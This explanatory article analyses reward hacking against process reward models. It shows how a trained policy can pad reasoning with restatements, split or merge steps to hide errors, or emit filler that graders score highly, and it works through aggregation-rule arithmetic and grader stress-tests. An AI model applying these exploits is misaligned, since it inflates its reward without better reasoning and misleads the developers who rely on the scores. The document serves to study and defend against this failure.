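# How language models exploit step-by-step grading when they choose where steps begin and end

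## Reasoning steps, step graders and who draws the boundaries

Large language models usually work through a mathematical or logical problem in writing before they state an answer. A process reward model (PRM), or step grader, is a second model that scores each step of that reasoning. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several finished solutions and as a reward when they train the language model further. The model being trained, called the policy, usually writes the marks that separate its steps, such as line breaks or the words "Step 3". It therefore influences how many scores its work receives and how much text each score covers. Depending on how the scores combine into a reward, the policy may get a higher reward by dividing the same reasoning differently.

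### What a step grader computes

A PRM takes in the problem, the steps so far and the newest step, and returns a number, often between 0 and 1. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes an algebra problem that asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5, whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The solution below contains a deliberate mistake, and its scores are invented for illustration.

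| Step | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x. | 0.99 |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7. | 0.98 |
| 3 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | 0.98 |
| 4 | Then 5x = 2(3x − 7). | 0.97 |
| 5 | So 5x = 6x − 7. | 0.05 |
| 6 | So x = 7. | 0.08 |

Step 5 should read 5x = 6x − 14, which leads to the correct answer, 14. An outcome reward, by contrast, is a single number for the whole solution. When the correct answer is known, a program can compute a verifiable reward by comparing the solution's answer, 7, with 14 and returning 0. It would also return 0 for a page of nonsense. Without such a check, developers can train an outcome reward model to predict whether the solution is right. Sullivan and Koller (2026) observe in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that an outcome reward model is formally a PRM for which the entire response is one step.

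Much of the interest in PRMs comes from the partial credit they allow for correct steps in a wrong solution, which an outcome reward doesn't give. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong solutions from a training run and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. These correct opening steps, called the "good prefix", made up 34% of the steps on average. Both figures count steps, so dividing the same text differently would change them. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts, but when it restarted from the good prefix of a failed attempt, at least one of 32 continuations reached the right answer.

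### Where the step labels come from

A PRM learns from labelled steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the sources of these labels into human annotation, automated supervision and mixtures of the two. Later work followed the example of two projects from 2023.

In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions. The labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. Their instructions defined a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. In a first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labelers extended solutions one step at a time, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral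 steps that were sensible but made almost no progress. When the team later used the trained grader to rank solutions, it counted neutral steps as positive. This choice barely affected ranking accuracy (78.2% against 77.4% under the team's preferred scoring rule), but it meant the score no longer distinguished steps that made progress from those that were only correct.

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues replaced them with sampling in *Math-Shepherd* (December 2023). To label a step, they had a language model finish the solution from that point eight times and counted how many of the endings reached the known answer. Their "soft" label is the fraction that succeed, while the "hard" label is 1 if any of the eight succeeds and 0 otherwise. If seven of the eight continuations from step 4 of the algebra example reach 14, the soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1. If only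 one of the eight continuations from the faulty step 5 corrects the error and reaches 14, the soft label is 0.125 but the hard label is still 1, so a grader trained on hard labels learns to score a false equation as a good step.

As this example suggests, graders' scores can mean different things. Graders of the PRM800K kind estimate whether a step is correct. Graders trained on sampled continuations estimate the chance of eventual success, which reinforcement learning researchers call a value. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds on ProcessBench, a benchmark on which a grader must find the first incorrect step of a solution or recognise that there is none. A grader trained on 860,000 solutions with labels from sampled continuations scored 40.1 on average. Training on the same solutions with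 labels from a language model acting as judge gave 46.5, and a grader trained on about 264,000 human-labelled samples reached 56.5. The order was reversed when the graders had to pick the best of eight solutions, although the gaps were small (65.9% with sampled labels, 65.3% with the language model's labels and 64.9% with human labels). A grader can evidently be good at predicting which solutions will turn out right but poor at identifying which step went wrong.

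Correctness graders and value graders both fail to measure whether a solution needs a step. If a model inserted "A fraction has a numerator and a denominator" as a separate step between steps 2 and 3, a correctness grader should score it highly because it is true. A value grader should give it roughly the same score as step 2, because it barely changes the chance of reaching 14.

More recent work has added new sources of labels but has not settled what a label should record. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) has a language model check each step 16 times and takes the majority verdict. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates steps into Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, and marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, so the two can place the "first error"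 of the same proof at different steps. *LeanPRM* also labeled one sound step "incorrect" because its Lean version named a library result in a form the software did not accept.

### Training on the scores

The most common way to train a policy on such scores comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the policy writes a group of solutions, 64 in the original experiments. A reward model scores them. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each solution, which expresses how much better it did than the rest of its group:

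advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of four solutions to the algebra problem are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. An update to the policy then makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely, and the cycle repeats with new solutions from the updated policy.

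*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for step scores. It pools the scores of all steps in the group, normalises them in the same way, and gives each token (a word or fragment of a word) the sum of the normalised scores of every step that ends at or after it. The number of steps therefore directly affects the sum. Other aggregation rules (formulas that turn step scores into a reward) use the mean or the minimum.

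The update depends only on the scores, not on the developer's intentions, and it applies to every token in a solution, including line breaks and step labels. If solutions with more line breaks tend to earn a higher advantage, the policy will write more line breaks, even if they have nothing to do with the quality of the mathematics.

The resulting problem is a form of reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without a matching improvement in what the reward was supposed to measure. In a typical case from *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising during training, while the policy's task completion rate peaked and then fell. Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit because a program compares the answer with a known one. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a PRM brings back the risk of reward hacking at the step level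 because it is a learned judge.

This has affected how developers use PRMs. According to *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), interest in process rewards declined once strong outcome-based methods appeared. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, concludes that PRMs are often better for choosing among solutions to multi-step problems, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. However, a policy that Rahman and colleagues trained on the overall verdict of a step-by-step grader averaged 47.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained with a verifiable reward.

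### How a solution gets its steps

A policy produces one continuous sequence of tokens, which has to be divided into steps, but there is no agreed definition of a step. Liu, Xu and colleagues list defining one among the difficulties of building process reward models (PRMs), because language models write in such different styles. In practice, developers mostly divide the text at marks that a program can easily find.

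Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines. Lightman and colleagues split them at single line breaks, after fine-tuning their solution-writing model on examples in that format so that it would produce the breaks. Other solutions number their steps explicitly, as in the public dataset *dart mistral orm*, where steps open with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned their policy to enclose every step in a pair of tags, using 113,000 problems with solutions in that form. A program can also split solutions at the ends of sentences, which requires no special format.

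The grader, like the program, depends on these marks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a PRM typically receives its training signal only at step boundaries, such as newline tokens. The placement of the boundaries therefore determines where scores appear.

| Boundary | Can the policy move it? | What moving it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Blank line or line break | Yes | Adding or leaving out a break, with no change of wording |
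| "Step k" label | Yes | Writing more or fewer labels |
| Step tags learned in fine-tuning | Yes | Opening and closing the tags at other places |
| End of a sentence | Yes, with some rewording | Writing shorter sentences, or joining clauses with semicolons |

Fine-tuning trains the policy to write steps of a certain size, but that size can change once reinforcement learning begins. Format checks do not necessarily prevent this. The one that Rahman and colleagues describe requires a single final answer with no text after it, and a solution can meet that requirement with three steps or thirty. Many training runs also penalize drift from the original model, which probably slows changes in step size, though an extra line break is only a small departure.

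Developers can split a response into steps without relying on marks the policy writes, for example by cutting after a fixed number of tokens. Sullivan and Koller also mention cutting where the policy was most uncertain about its next token, although the position of those cuts still depends on the policy.

### Ranking and training

None of this caused much trouble in the work that made PRMs popular. Lightman and colleagues kept their solution-writing model fixed, deliberately doing no reinforcement learning on it, and used their PRM only to rank existing solutions. The division into steps could still distort a ranking, because they multiplied the step scores together, which they noted creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps. But the model was never trained on these scores, so it couldn't adapt to the bias. At worst, the procedure picked a somewhat inferior solution, without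 affecting the solutions the model wrote later.

Good performance at ranking answers is weak evidence that a grader is safe to train on, because a bias that changes only a few close rankings can steadily influence how the policy writes over hundreds of training updates. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested the same grader in both roles. When it chose among 1,024 answers to each problem in the MATH dataset, it was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. When they trained policies on its scores alone, reward hacking eventually appeared in every experiment, even under the most stable formula they tried.

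### Choosing where to cut and choosing what to write

A policy under training can influence a step grader in two ways, which discussions of reward hacking often fail to distinguish. One is by choosing where steps begin and end. In some runs by Cheng and colleagues, the advantage formula included a baseline that penalised responses with more steps. The policy ended up writing a single, very long step, so the grader had no separate steps to grade.

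The policy also controls what the steps contain. In other runs it wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." instead of solving the problem, and the grader gave it high rewards. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the grader processing text from left to right, so that it scored a harmless opening without the information that no solution would follow. Different boundaries would not have helped, because the grader misjudged the text itself.

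In clear cases, we can tell whether a policy gained reward through its choice of boundaries or its choice of words by deleting the boundary marks from two solutions and comparing the remaining text. If the text is identical, any difference in reward comes from the boundaries. This is the case when a policy splits one line of algebra into three steps, or merges a doubtful inference into the sound step before it. Padding, the addition of correct steps that contribute nothing, changes the text too, but under some reward formulas the extra sentences raise the reward only because each one counts as a separate step. A rule that stops the policy from choosing boundaries removes the gains from splitting and merging. It may reduce the gains from padding, and it has no direct effect on a grader that gives higher scores to solutions that thank it.

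## What the scoring rule pays for splitting, merging and repeating

The aggregation rule determines how much a policy can gain by splitting, merging or repeating steps, and we can calculate the gain before training a model. Suppose a wrong solution has six steps, with an error only in the fourth, and a correctness grader gives them hypothetical scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Steps 5 and 6 score well because they follow correctly from the earlier steps, including the mistaken one.

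A developer can turn the six scores into one reward by taking their sum, mean, minimum or product, or by using only the last score. Most of these rules were already used to rank finished solutions. *VersaPRM* (2025), a step grader for several subjects, uses the minimum, the mean and the last score.

The policy could respond honestly and correct step 4, which would then score 0.9. It has three other options:

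- It can insert four restatements of earlier results before the final step, each scoring 0.95.
- It can split each of steps 1 to 3 into two steps that again score 0.9.
- It can merge steps 3 to 5 into one long step, in which the grader partly overlooks the error and gives 0.6.

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.7 | 0.783 | 0.2 | 0.118 | 0.9 |
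| Error corrected | 5.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.9 |
| Four restatements added | 8.5 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.096 | 0.9 |
| Steps 1 to 3 split in two | 7.4 | 0.822 | 0.2 | 0.086 | 0.9 |
| Steps 3 to 5 merged | 3.3 | 0.825 | 0.6 | 0.437 | 0.9 |

### What each rule rewards

Under the sum, any step with a positive score raises the reward. A single restatement adds 0.95, more than the 0.7 the policy would gain by correcting its mistake. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) traces the problem to the sum measuring how many steps are valid, when a chain of reasoning is valid only if every step is. If each step counts 1 when valid and 0 otherwise, 100 independent steps that are each 99% likely to be valid have an expected sum of 99, but the chance that all of them are valid is only 0.37.

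The product of the step scores comes closer to that chance and reverses the incentives. Each extra score below 1 shrinks the product, so padding and splitting lower the policy's reward, while merging raises it. Splitting would have no effect if the grader were perfectly consistent. If a step has a 0.9 chance of being correct, two equal halves should score about 0.949 each, which multiply back to 0.9. However, the usual training of a grader does not enforce this consistency.

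Adding steps can never raise the minimum step score, but may lower it, because any new step could score below the others. The policy can raise the minimum only by improving the worst step or by getting the grader to score it higher, for example by merging it with another step.

Nothing in the table changes the last score, but the policy can raise it to 0.95 by moving one restatement to the end. How much this matters depends on the grader. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last score worked rather poorly for graders trained on human step labels and much better for those trained on sampled continuations. This is probably because a value grader's last score estimates whether the whole solution succeeds, while a correctness grader's last score mainly concerns the last step.

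An early training study, *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023), also included the maximum step score, on the idea that one decisively good step might be enough to reach a correct answer. Under that rule, the error in step 4 doesn't affect the reward, and one restatement raises it from 0.9 to 0.95.

### When padding raises a mean

A mean looks like an obvious remedy for the faults of a sum. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, averages step scores so that a longer run earns nothing extra for taking more steps. That holds only if the additional steps are of average quality. Suppose a solution has k steps and the policy adds m more. The old scores add up to k times the old average, and the new ones contribute m times their own average. Dividing the total by k + m and subtracting the old average gives:

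change in mean = m/(k + m) × (average of added steps − old average)

Under the mean, padding raises the reward only if the added steps score higher on average than the existing ones, a condition that Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) state as a theorem in *EST-PRM*. In the example, the four added steps raise the mean by 4/10 × (0.95 − 0.783), or 0.067. Further restatements can bring the mean closer to 0.95 but never to it. The policy would need 15 restatements to get a higher reward than it would by correcting the error, whereas under the sum it would need only one.

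Padding raises the mean scores of bad solutions most. If a correct solution has six steps that all score 0.9, four restatements raise its mean by only 0.02, to 0.92. If both solutions are padded this way, the correct one's lead over the faulty one shrinks from 0.117 to 0.07. In general, padding two solutions of equal length in the same way multiplies the gap between their means by k/(k + m). *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) describes this as dilution, in which high-scoring additions let the policy raise its reward without repairing its weakest reasoning.

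The same formula covers splitting. Dividing a step into two that both keep its score is equivalent to adding a copy of it, so splitting a step that scores above the average raises the mean. The fragments may also score higher than the original. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which splitting at blank lines turned "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" into a step of its own, which contains nothing for a correctness grader to fault. Splitting the faulty step can also raise the mean. If the policy separates a sound first half, scoring 0.9, from a second half that contains the error and still scores 0.2, the mean rises from 0.783 to 0.8.

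A value grader should score a restatement about the same as the step before it. The policy would therefore gain by adding restatements early, while its chances of success still look good, and lose by adding them after an error that has lowered the grader's scores.

Combining the mean step score with a verifiable reward limits the benefit of padding in some groups of solutions but not in others. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu and colleagues) describes a reward from Zou and colleagues that takes a weighted average of the mean step score and the correctness of the answer (1 or 0). With equal weights, padding lifts the wrong solution from 0.39 to 0.425, still far below the 0.95 of a correct solution whose steps average 0.9. But if all four solutions in a group are wrong, correctness no longer separates them. Suppose three have a mean of 0.783 and the padded one has 0.85. GRPO's formula then gives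 the padded solution an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would be the same if padding had raised the mean by only 0.001. Real solutions also differ in other ways, so a tiny gain would usually count for less. Even so, padding is most effective on hard problems, where every attempt fails.

### Positive and negative scores

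When step scores are summed, the incentive to add steps depends on which step quality the developer scores as zero. Subtracting 1 from every score keeps the steps in the same order, but every imperfect step now lowers the total. The original solution now sums to −1.3. Adding the four restatements lowers that to −1.5, and merging steps 3 to 5 raises it to −0.7. Under a mean or a minimum, the subtraction lowers every solution's score by exactly 1, so it doesn't affect comparisons between solutions.

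*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct as one possible process reward. This reward is never positive, because a probability is at most 1. The sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so it creates the same incentives as the product. The score is about −2.14 for the original solution, −2.34 with the restatements and −0.83 after the merge.

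Training algorithms often shift the scores. The step-score version of GRPO normalises them, then gives each token the total for its own step and all later ones. Suppose the group's average is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.25, and that adding restatements leaves both roughly unchanged. A score of 0.9 becomes +0.4, a restatement's 0.95 becomes +0.6, and the 0.2 for faulty step 4 becomes −2.4. In the original solution, the tokens of step 4 receive −2.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = −1.6, so training discourages them. Four restatements after the error add 2.4 and bring the total to +0.8, so training makes the mistake more likely.

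This incentive weakens once most solutions in the group contain restatements, because the average step score moves towards 0.95 and each new restatement earns less. Summing the step scores does not by itself limit the incentive in this way.

A baseline can instead reward merging steps. In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, one baseline led a policy to write a single, very long step. It subtracts the average step reward of the other solutions once for every step. Suppose a solution's total reward is 0.6 regardless of how many steps it has, and the average elsewhere is 0.1 per step. At the start of a six-step solution, the advantage is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. With three steps it is 0.3, and with one step it is 0.5. The policy gains by merging even if the grader never misses an error. If the average were negative, the advantage would increase with the number of steps.

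### Discounting later steps

In reinforcement learning, the value of a step usually includes later rewards, often with a discount. Cheng and colleagues give the standard form, which multiplies the next step's reward by a factor γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, the original solution is worth 3.71 from its first step, compared with 4.7 without a discount. Adding four restatements at the end raises this to 5.44, and adding them at the beginning, where the discount affects them least, raises it to 5.70. The discount limits how much padding can raise the value, since an endless series of steps scoring 0.95 would be worth 9.5, but padding still increases the value of solutions well below that limit.

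When the reward comes only at the end, a discount per step favours merging steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.59 at the first of six steps and 0.39 at the first of ten, but keeps its full value if the whole solution is one step. Developers can avoid this by removing the discount or applying it per token. With a per-token discount, step boundaries don't affect the value of the final reward, although shorter solutions are still favoured.

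### Counting the steps before the first error

Some rewards use the grader only to find the first incorrect step. Liu and colleagues describe one, from Chen and colleagues, that gives a wrong solution partial credit based on the share of its steps that come before the first error. In the example, the share is 3 of 6, or 50%. Splitting each of the three correct steps in two raises it to 6 of 9, or 67%, with no change in the reasoning. Adding correct steps before the error always raises the share, because it adds the same number to the top and bottom of a fraction smaller than 1.

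The policy can also shorten the rest of the solution. Merging steps 4 to 6 into one raises the share to 3 of 4, and so does stopping immediately after the error. Combining the split and the merge gives 6 of 7, or 86%, even though the solution still contains the same error.

Counting tokens instead of steps prevents one of these exploits. The basic version of Liu and colleagues' own method assigns a partial reward to every token in the good prefix, so splitting steps 1 to 3 gains nothing, but splitting the faulty step still increases the reward. If each step has 50 tokens and the error occupies the last 10 tokens of step 4, the good prefix is 150 of 300 tokens. By making the first 40 tokens of step 4 a separate step, the policy extends the prefix to 190. Those 40 tokens may well be sound, which arguably makes the new division more accurate. However, the policy gets the extra reward for finer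 steps, and it can keep splitting to move text out of the penalised region.

### Do graders overlook errors in long steps?

The gain from merging depends on the example's assumption that the merged step scores 0.6. To raise the reward, the merged step must score above 0.2 under the minimum, above 0.162 under the product (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9) and above 0.433 under the mean. Under the plain sum it would need more than 2.0, which is impossible because scores range from 0 to 1. If the grader detected the error as reliably as before and gave the merged step 0.2, the minimum would stay at 0.2 and the mean would fall to 0.725. The product would still rise, to 0.146, because merging removes two factors below 1.

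Under the minimum and the mean, then, merging steps raises the score only if an error is easier to miss in a long step. The closest evidence that it is comes from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), which cuts a proof into chunks of at most k lines and has a language model examine each one in a separate review. This detected errors better than one review of the whole proof, and better than several whole-proof reviews using a similar amount of computation. Detection improved further as the chunks became smaller. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) also search for errors in a whole solution and then in ever smaller parts of it, reasoning that this focuses attention on specific claims. They found that, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model scored 0.90 at judging whether a particular suspected error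 was serious, but only 0.68 at judging a whole solution.

Results on how the length of an entire response affects error detection are mixed. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a general-purpose language model acting as judge detected fewer errors as responses grew, and did worst when the error was in the middle. A classifier, which is closer in design to most PRMs, was less sensitive to length and did best on errors near the end. If the classifier's pattern also holds within steps, a PRM would be most likely to miss an error that comes early in a long step and is followed by sound text. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the size of a formal proof, up to a few hundred steps, had little effect on how well models checked it. In *StepBench* (2026), a test on practical procedures, Gemini 3 Flash detected incorrect steps more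 often in long procedures (80.3% with nine or more steps, 68.5% with four), whereas the small model Qwen3 4B did worse as procedures grew.

Other studies suggest that smaller units don't necessarily help. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested a checker that saw the whole solution but judged one step per call. It raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors, and it needed about 56 calls to find as many errors as a single call on the whole solution. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps and measured how well other language models could tell right answers from wrong ones. On grade-school problems, these raters did slightly worse with the rewritten explanations for all three models that had produced the answers. On competition problems, the effect was small, sometimes positive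 and sometimes negative.

Xiong and colleagues argue that very short steps also cause problems, because a fragment often contains too little for a judge to evaluate. They taught a small model to divide its solutions into coherent chunks, which reduced the average from 9.6 steps per solution to 6.0. Judges trained by reinforcement learning on these chunks scored 36.1 and 36.2 on ProcessBench under two labelling schemes, compared with 32.4 and 31.0 for judges trained on blank-line splits. With ordinary supervised training, there was practically no difference. The longer steps in this study were complete units of reasoning, quite different from those a policy would produce by merging steps to hide a mistake.

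There is therefore little direct evidence on the question. These studies change the reviewer's instructions, the wording, the training data or the length of the whole text. None keeps a solution's wording fixed, moves only the step boundaries around a known error, and records how the faulty step's score changes. Smaller units probably help a reviewer who is told to search each one, but the claim that longer steps make an ordinary step grader easier to fool is still an assumption.

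It's also unclear what score a merged step should get. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that merging more than two steps produces so many combinations of labels that a consistent rule is hard to define. In *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) give a merged step the label of its last part. In their seven-step example, where steps 4 and 7 are wrong, a window of three would combine step 4 with the correct steps 5 and 6 and label the result correct. Adding merged pairs of steps to the training data improved the ranking of finished solutions by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the grader and the benchmark. But a grader that fully learned this labeling rule would score the merged step in the running example at about 0.9 instead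 of 0.6, and scoring by the minimum would then reward the merge as much as an actual correction.

### What arithmetic cannot show

These calculations compare the rewards of finished solutions, but they don't show whether training will lead a policy to the higher-reward one. A policy learns only from the solutions it samples. If every solution in a group has the same steps and the same boundaries, the update has no difference in splitting or padding to reinforce, however much either would raise the reward.

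When the reward is the sum of the step scores, padding is probably the easiest exploit to find. Solutions already vary in length, and each extra step with a positive score raises the reward whether the solution is right or wrong, so the policy can learn to pad gradually. When the reward is the lowest step score, hiding an error is harder to find by chance. The policy has to write a wrong solution and merge the faulty step with its neighbours, and the grader has to miss the error as a result. Merging two sound steps doesn't raise the reward if the worst step is elsewhere, so small gains don't steadily lead the policy to this exploit.

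The example also assumes that the fourth restatement scores as highly as the first, but a grader could give repeated steps lower scores, or respond unpredictably to text unlike anything in its training data. A penalty for drifting from the original model could outweigh a small gain from padding, and padding may add little to the score of a policy that finds a better way to solve the problems.

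## Tests that alter a finished solution and grade it again

The example in the previous section assumed that a grader gives a restatement a score of 0.95. Researchers can check such assumptions without training a policy by altering a finished solution, keeping the mathematics the same, and comparing the grader's scores before and after. In June 2026, Shihab and colleagues used this method in EST-PRM to measure how five PRMs respond to padding. Other researchers have tested longer and shorter wording, and a few have divided the same text into steps in different ways.

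### Adding restatements

Shihab and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose language model, write five solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The model then altered half of the solutions by introducing an error near the middle, such as a sign flip, and carrying it through to a wrong answer. A program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. The team removed solutions that the program could not parse and altered solutions that failed human checks, which left 4,687.

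The researchers padded solutions with steps from a small set of templates. One template was "Let me restate what we have so far", followed by a paraphrase, and others were for announcing a check of the current state. For example, one solution had three steps, a = 6, b = 4 and a + b = 10. Its padded version had two more, a note that a is now defined and a note that both values are known. Three annotators, who did not see the graders' scores, examined a sample of 500 altered solutions. They found that 99.2% of the padded ones kept their final answer and 96.4% still had valid reasoning.

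The team then measured the inflation rate, which is the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10%, and the loss of correlation between score and correctness. The inflation rate indicates how often a policy would gain by padding. The loss of correlation indicates how much less useful the scores are for judging correctness once every solution contains padding. The two effects need not occur together, because raising every score by the same amount would leave the correlation unchanged, while shuffling the scores would destroy it without raising the average.

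All five PRMs scored a solution by averaging its step scores. For comparison, a smaller general-purpose model, Llama 3 8B, acted as a critic that read the whole solution and returned 0 if it found a flaw and 1 if it didn't. The last column of the table gives results for a different alteration, which puts a confident phrase such as "Clearly" or "By definition" at the start of each step without adding steps.

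| Grader | Correlation before | Correlation lost to padding | Inflation rate, padding | Inflation rate, confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 47.6% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 38.8% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 22.4% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | 1.9% | 2.8% |
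| Llama 3 8B as critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | – | – |

Padding raised almost half of the Qwen grader's scores by more than 10%. It reduced correlation more for the grade-school problems in the set, where the Qwen grader's correlation fell by 0.108. Solutions to those problems are shorter, so each added step has more weight in the mean.

The 10% threshold is relative. If scores run from 0 to 1, a solution that scores 0.3 needs only another 0.03 to count as inflated, while one that scores above 0.91 can never count. The measure therefore mostly registers gains by solutions that the grader rated poorly, and the team had deliberately corrupted half of the set. Shihab and colleagues give one rate for all solutions together, so padding may have raised the scores of nearly every bad solution under the Qwen grader, or of a mixture of good and bad ones. The first possibility would be worse for training,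 because padding would then mainly help wrong answers.

The low rate for RLHFlow is weak evidence that this grader resists padding. Its scores had little to do with correctness, and they may have had little room to rise. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested an RLHFlow grader that accepted 95% of correct steps but caught only 13% of faulty ones. A grader that approves nearly every step will rarely raise a score by 10%, whatever a policy adds.

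Song and colleagues also tested whether graders detect redundant steps. They had GPT-4o add such steps to correct solutions from PRM800K, about two in a fifteen-step solution, and counted a grader as right if it marked those steps down. On a scale where random guessing earns about 50, the 14 open PRMs averaged 50.5 and people scored 80.2. The Qwen grader scored 49.0, Math-Shepherd 44.0 and Skywork 56.4. A Qwen grader about ten times larger scored 50.4, so size did not help much. Developers therefore can't rely on the graders' scores to discourage padding.

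Judges that give one verdict on a whole solution seem less exposed. The Llama critic's correlation fell by only 0.010, probably because it doesn't average scores across steps. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a judge using a rubric also gave low scores to solutions that the researchers had made wordy but empty, even though these were by far the longest of seven kinds of flawed solution. However, those solutions had lost their supporting reasoning, so they were easier to reject than a sound solution with two restatements.

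### How the average can fall along with the correlation

Padding lowered Math-Shepherd's scores by 0.027 on average. Yet the correlation between its scores and correctness fell from 0.381 to 0.253, the largest drop of any grader.

The average score fell because Math-Shepherd rated the restatements slightly below the existing steps. Even so, 22.4% of solutions gained more than 10%. If padding lowered a correct solution from 0.80 to 0.70 and raised a wrong one from 0.40 to 0.45, for example, the average would fall by 0.025, the wrong solution would count as inflated, and the correct solution's lead would shrink from 0.40 to 0.25.

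A smaller lead does not by itself reduce the correlation. If every solution had the same number of steps and received the same number of restatements with the same score, padding would shrink all differences between solutions by the same factor, and the correlation would stay exactly where it was. It falls when padding affects solutions unevenly, in ways that have nothing to do with their correctness. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for this kind of noise, which they apply mainly to another of their alterations, changing the order of steps:

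new correlation = old correlation × σ / √(σ² + τ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the original scores and τ is that of the random changes. To bring 0.381 down to 0.253, τ would have to be about 1.13 times σ, so the changes would have to vary more than the scores. If the step scores are averaged, τ can be smaller, because padding also shrinks the differences between the original scores. In the team's short example, which has three original steps and two restatements, those differences shrink to 60% of their original size, so τ needs to be only about 0.68 times σ.

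The content of the added text evidently matters too. When the team inserted neutral filler instead of restatements, Math-Shepherd's correlation fell by only 0.012. This may be because a restatement's effect on the grader depends on which of the solution's claims it repeats, while filler affects every solution in much the same way.

Reordering steps, where their logic allowed it, harmed Math-Shepherd's grading even more. The correlation fell by 0.152, and 32.8% of scores rose by more than 10%. Skywork was also more sensitive to order than to padding. Its correlation fell by 0.115, and its inflation rate was 30.2%. A grader with a low inflation rate for padding may therefore still respond to other changes that don't affect the mathematics.

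### Attempts to detect padding

Shihab and colleagues tried three simple defences on Math-Shepherd, with thresholds set on 1,000 unaltered solutions. Each detected fewer than a fifth of the padded solutions.

| Defence | Padded solutions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lower of the PRM's and the critic's scores, and flag a rise of over 10% | 19% | 5% |
| Subtract 0.02 per step, and flag a rise of over 10% | 13% | 4% |
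| Flag scores outside the usual range | 0% | 1% |

The range check failed because padding moved scores within the normal range. The paper also defines the check as flagging unusually low scores, which does not help detect a policy that raises them.

A rule that looks for gains of more than 10% could not flag many more than 19% of padded solutions, because only 22.4% gained that much under Math-Shepherd. A more basic problem is that both this rule and the one that subtracts a penalty per step compare the padded solution with the original. During training, the policy supplies only one version of each solution, so the developer has no original to compare it with.

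The penalty per step could work better as part of the reward than as a detector. In the running example, four restatements raise the mean by 0.067 but would add a penalty of 0.08, so the policy would no longer gain by adding them. However, it would gain 0.04 by merging three steps into one, not counting any change in the grader's scores.

### Longer wording inside the same steps

Graders seem to do much better in a study from three months earlier, *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026). The team had GPT-4o reword solutions from ProcessBench, then compared the scores that two graders, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, gave the original and reworded versions. GPT-4o also checked that each new version was logically equivalent to the original, and the team inspected the pairs with large score changes by hand.

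Rewording changed the score by less than 0.1 for the great majority of solutions. More verbose wording lowered the Qwen grader's score by 0.01 on average and Skywork's by 0.03, while more concise wording lowered them by 0.01 and 0.04. The graders were less dependable when the researchers damaged the reasoning. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average but Skywork's by only 0.15.

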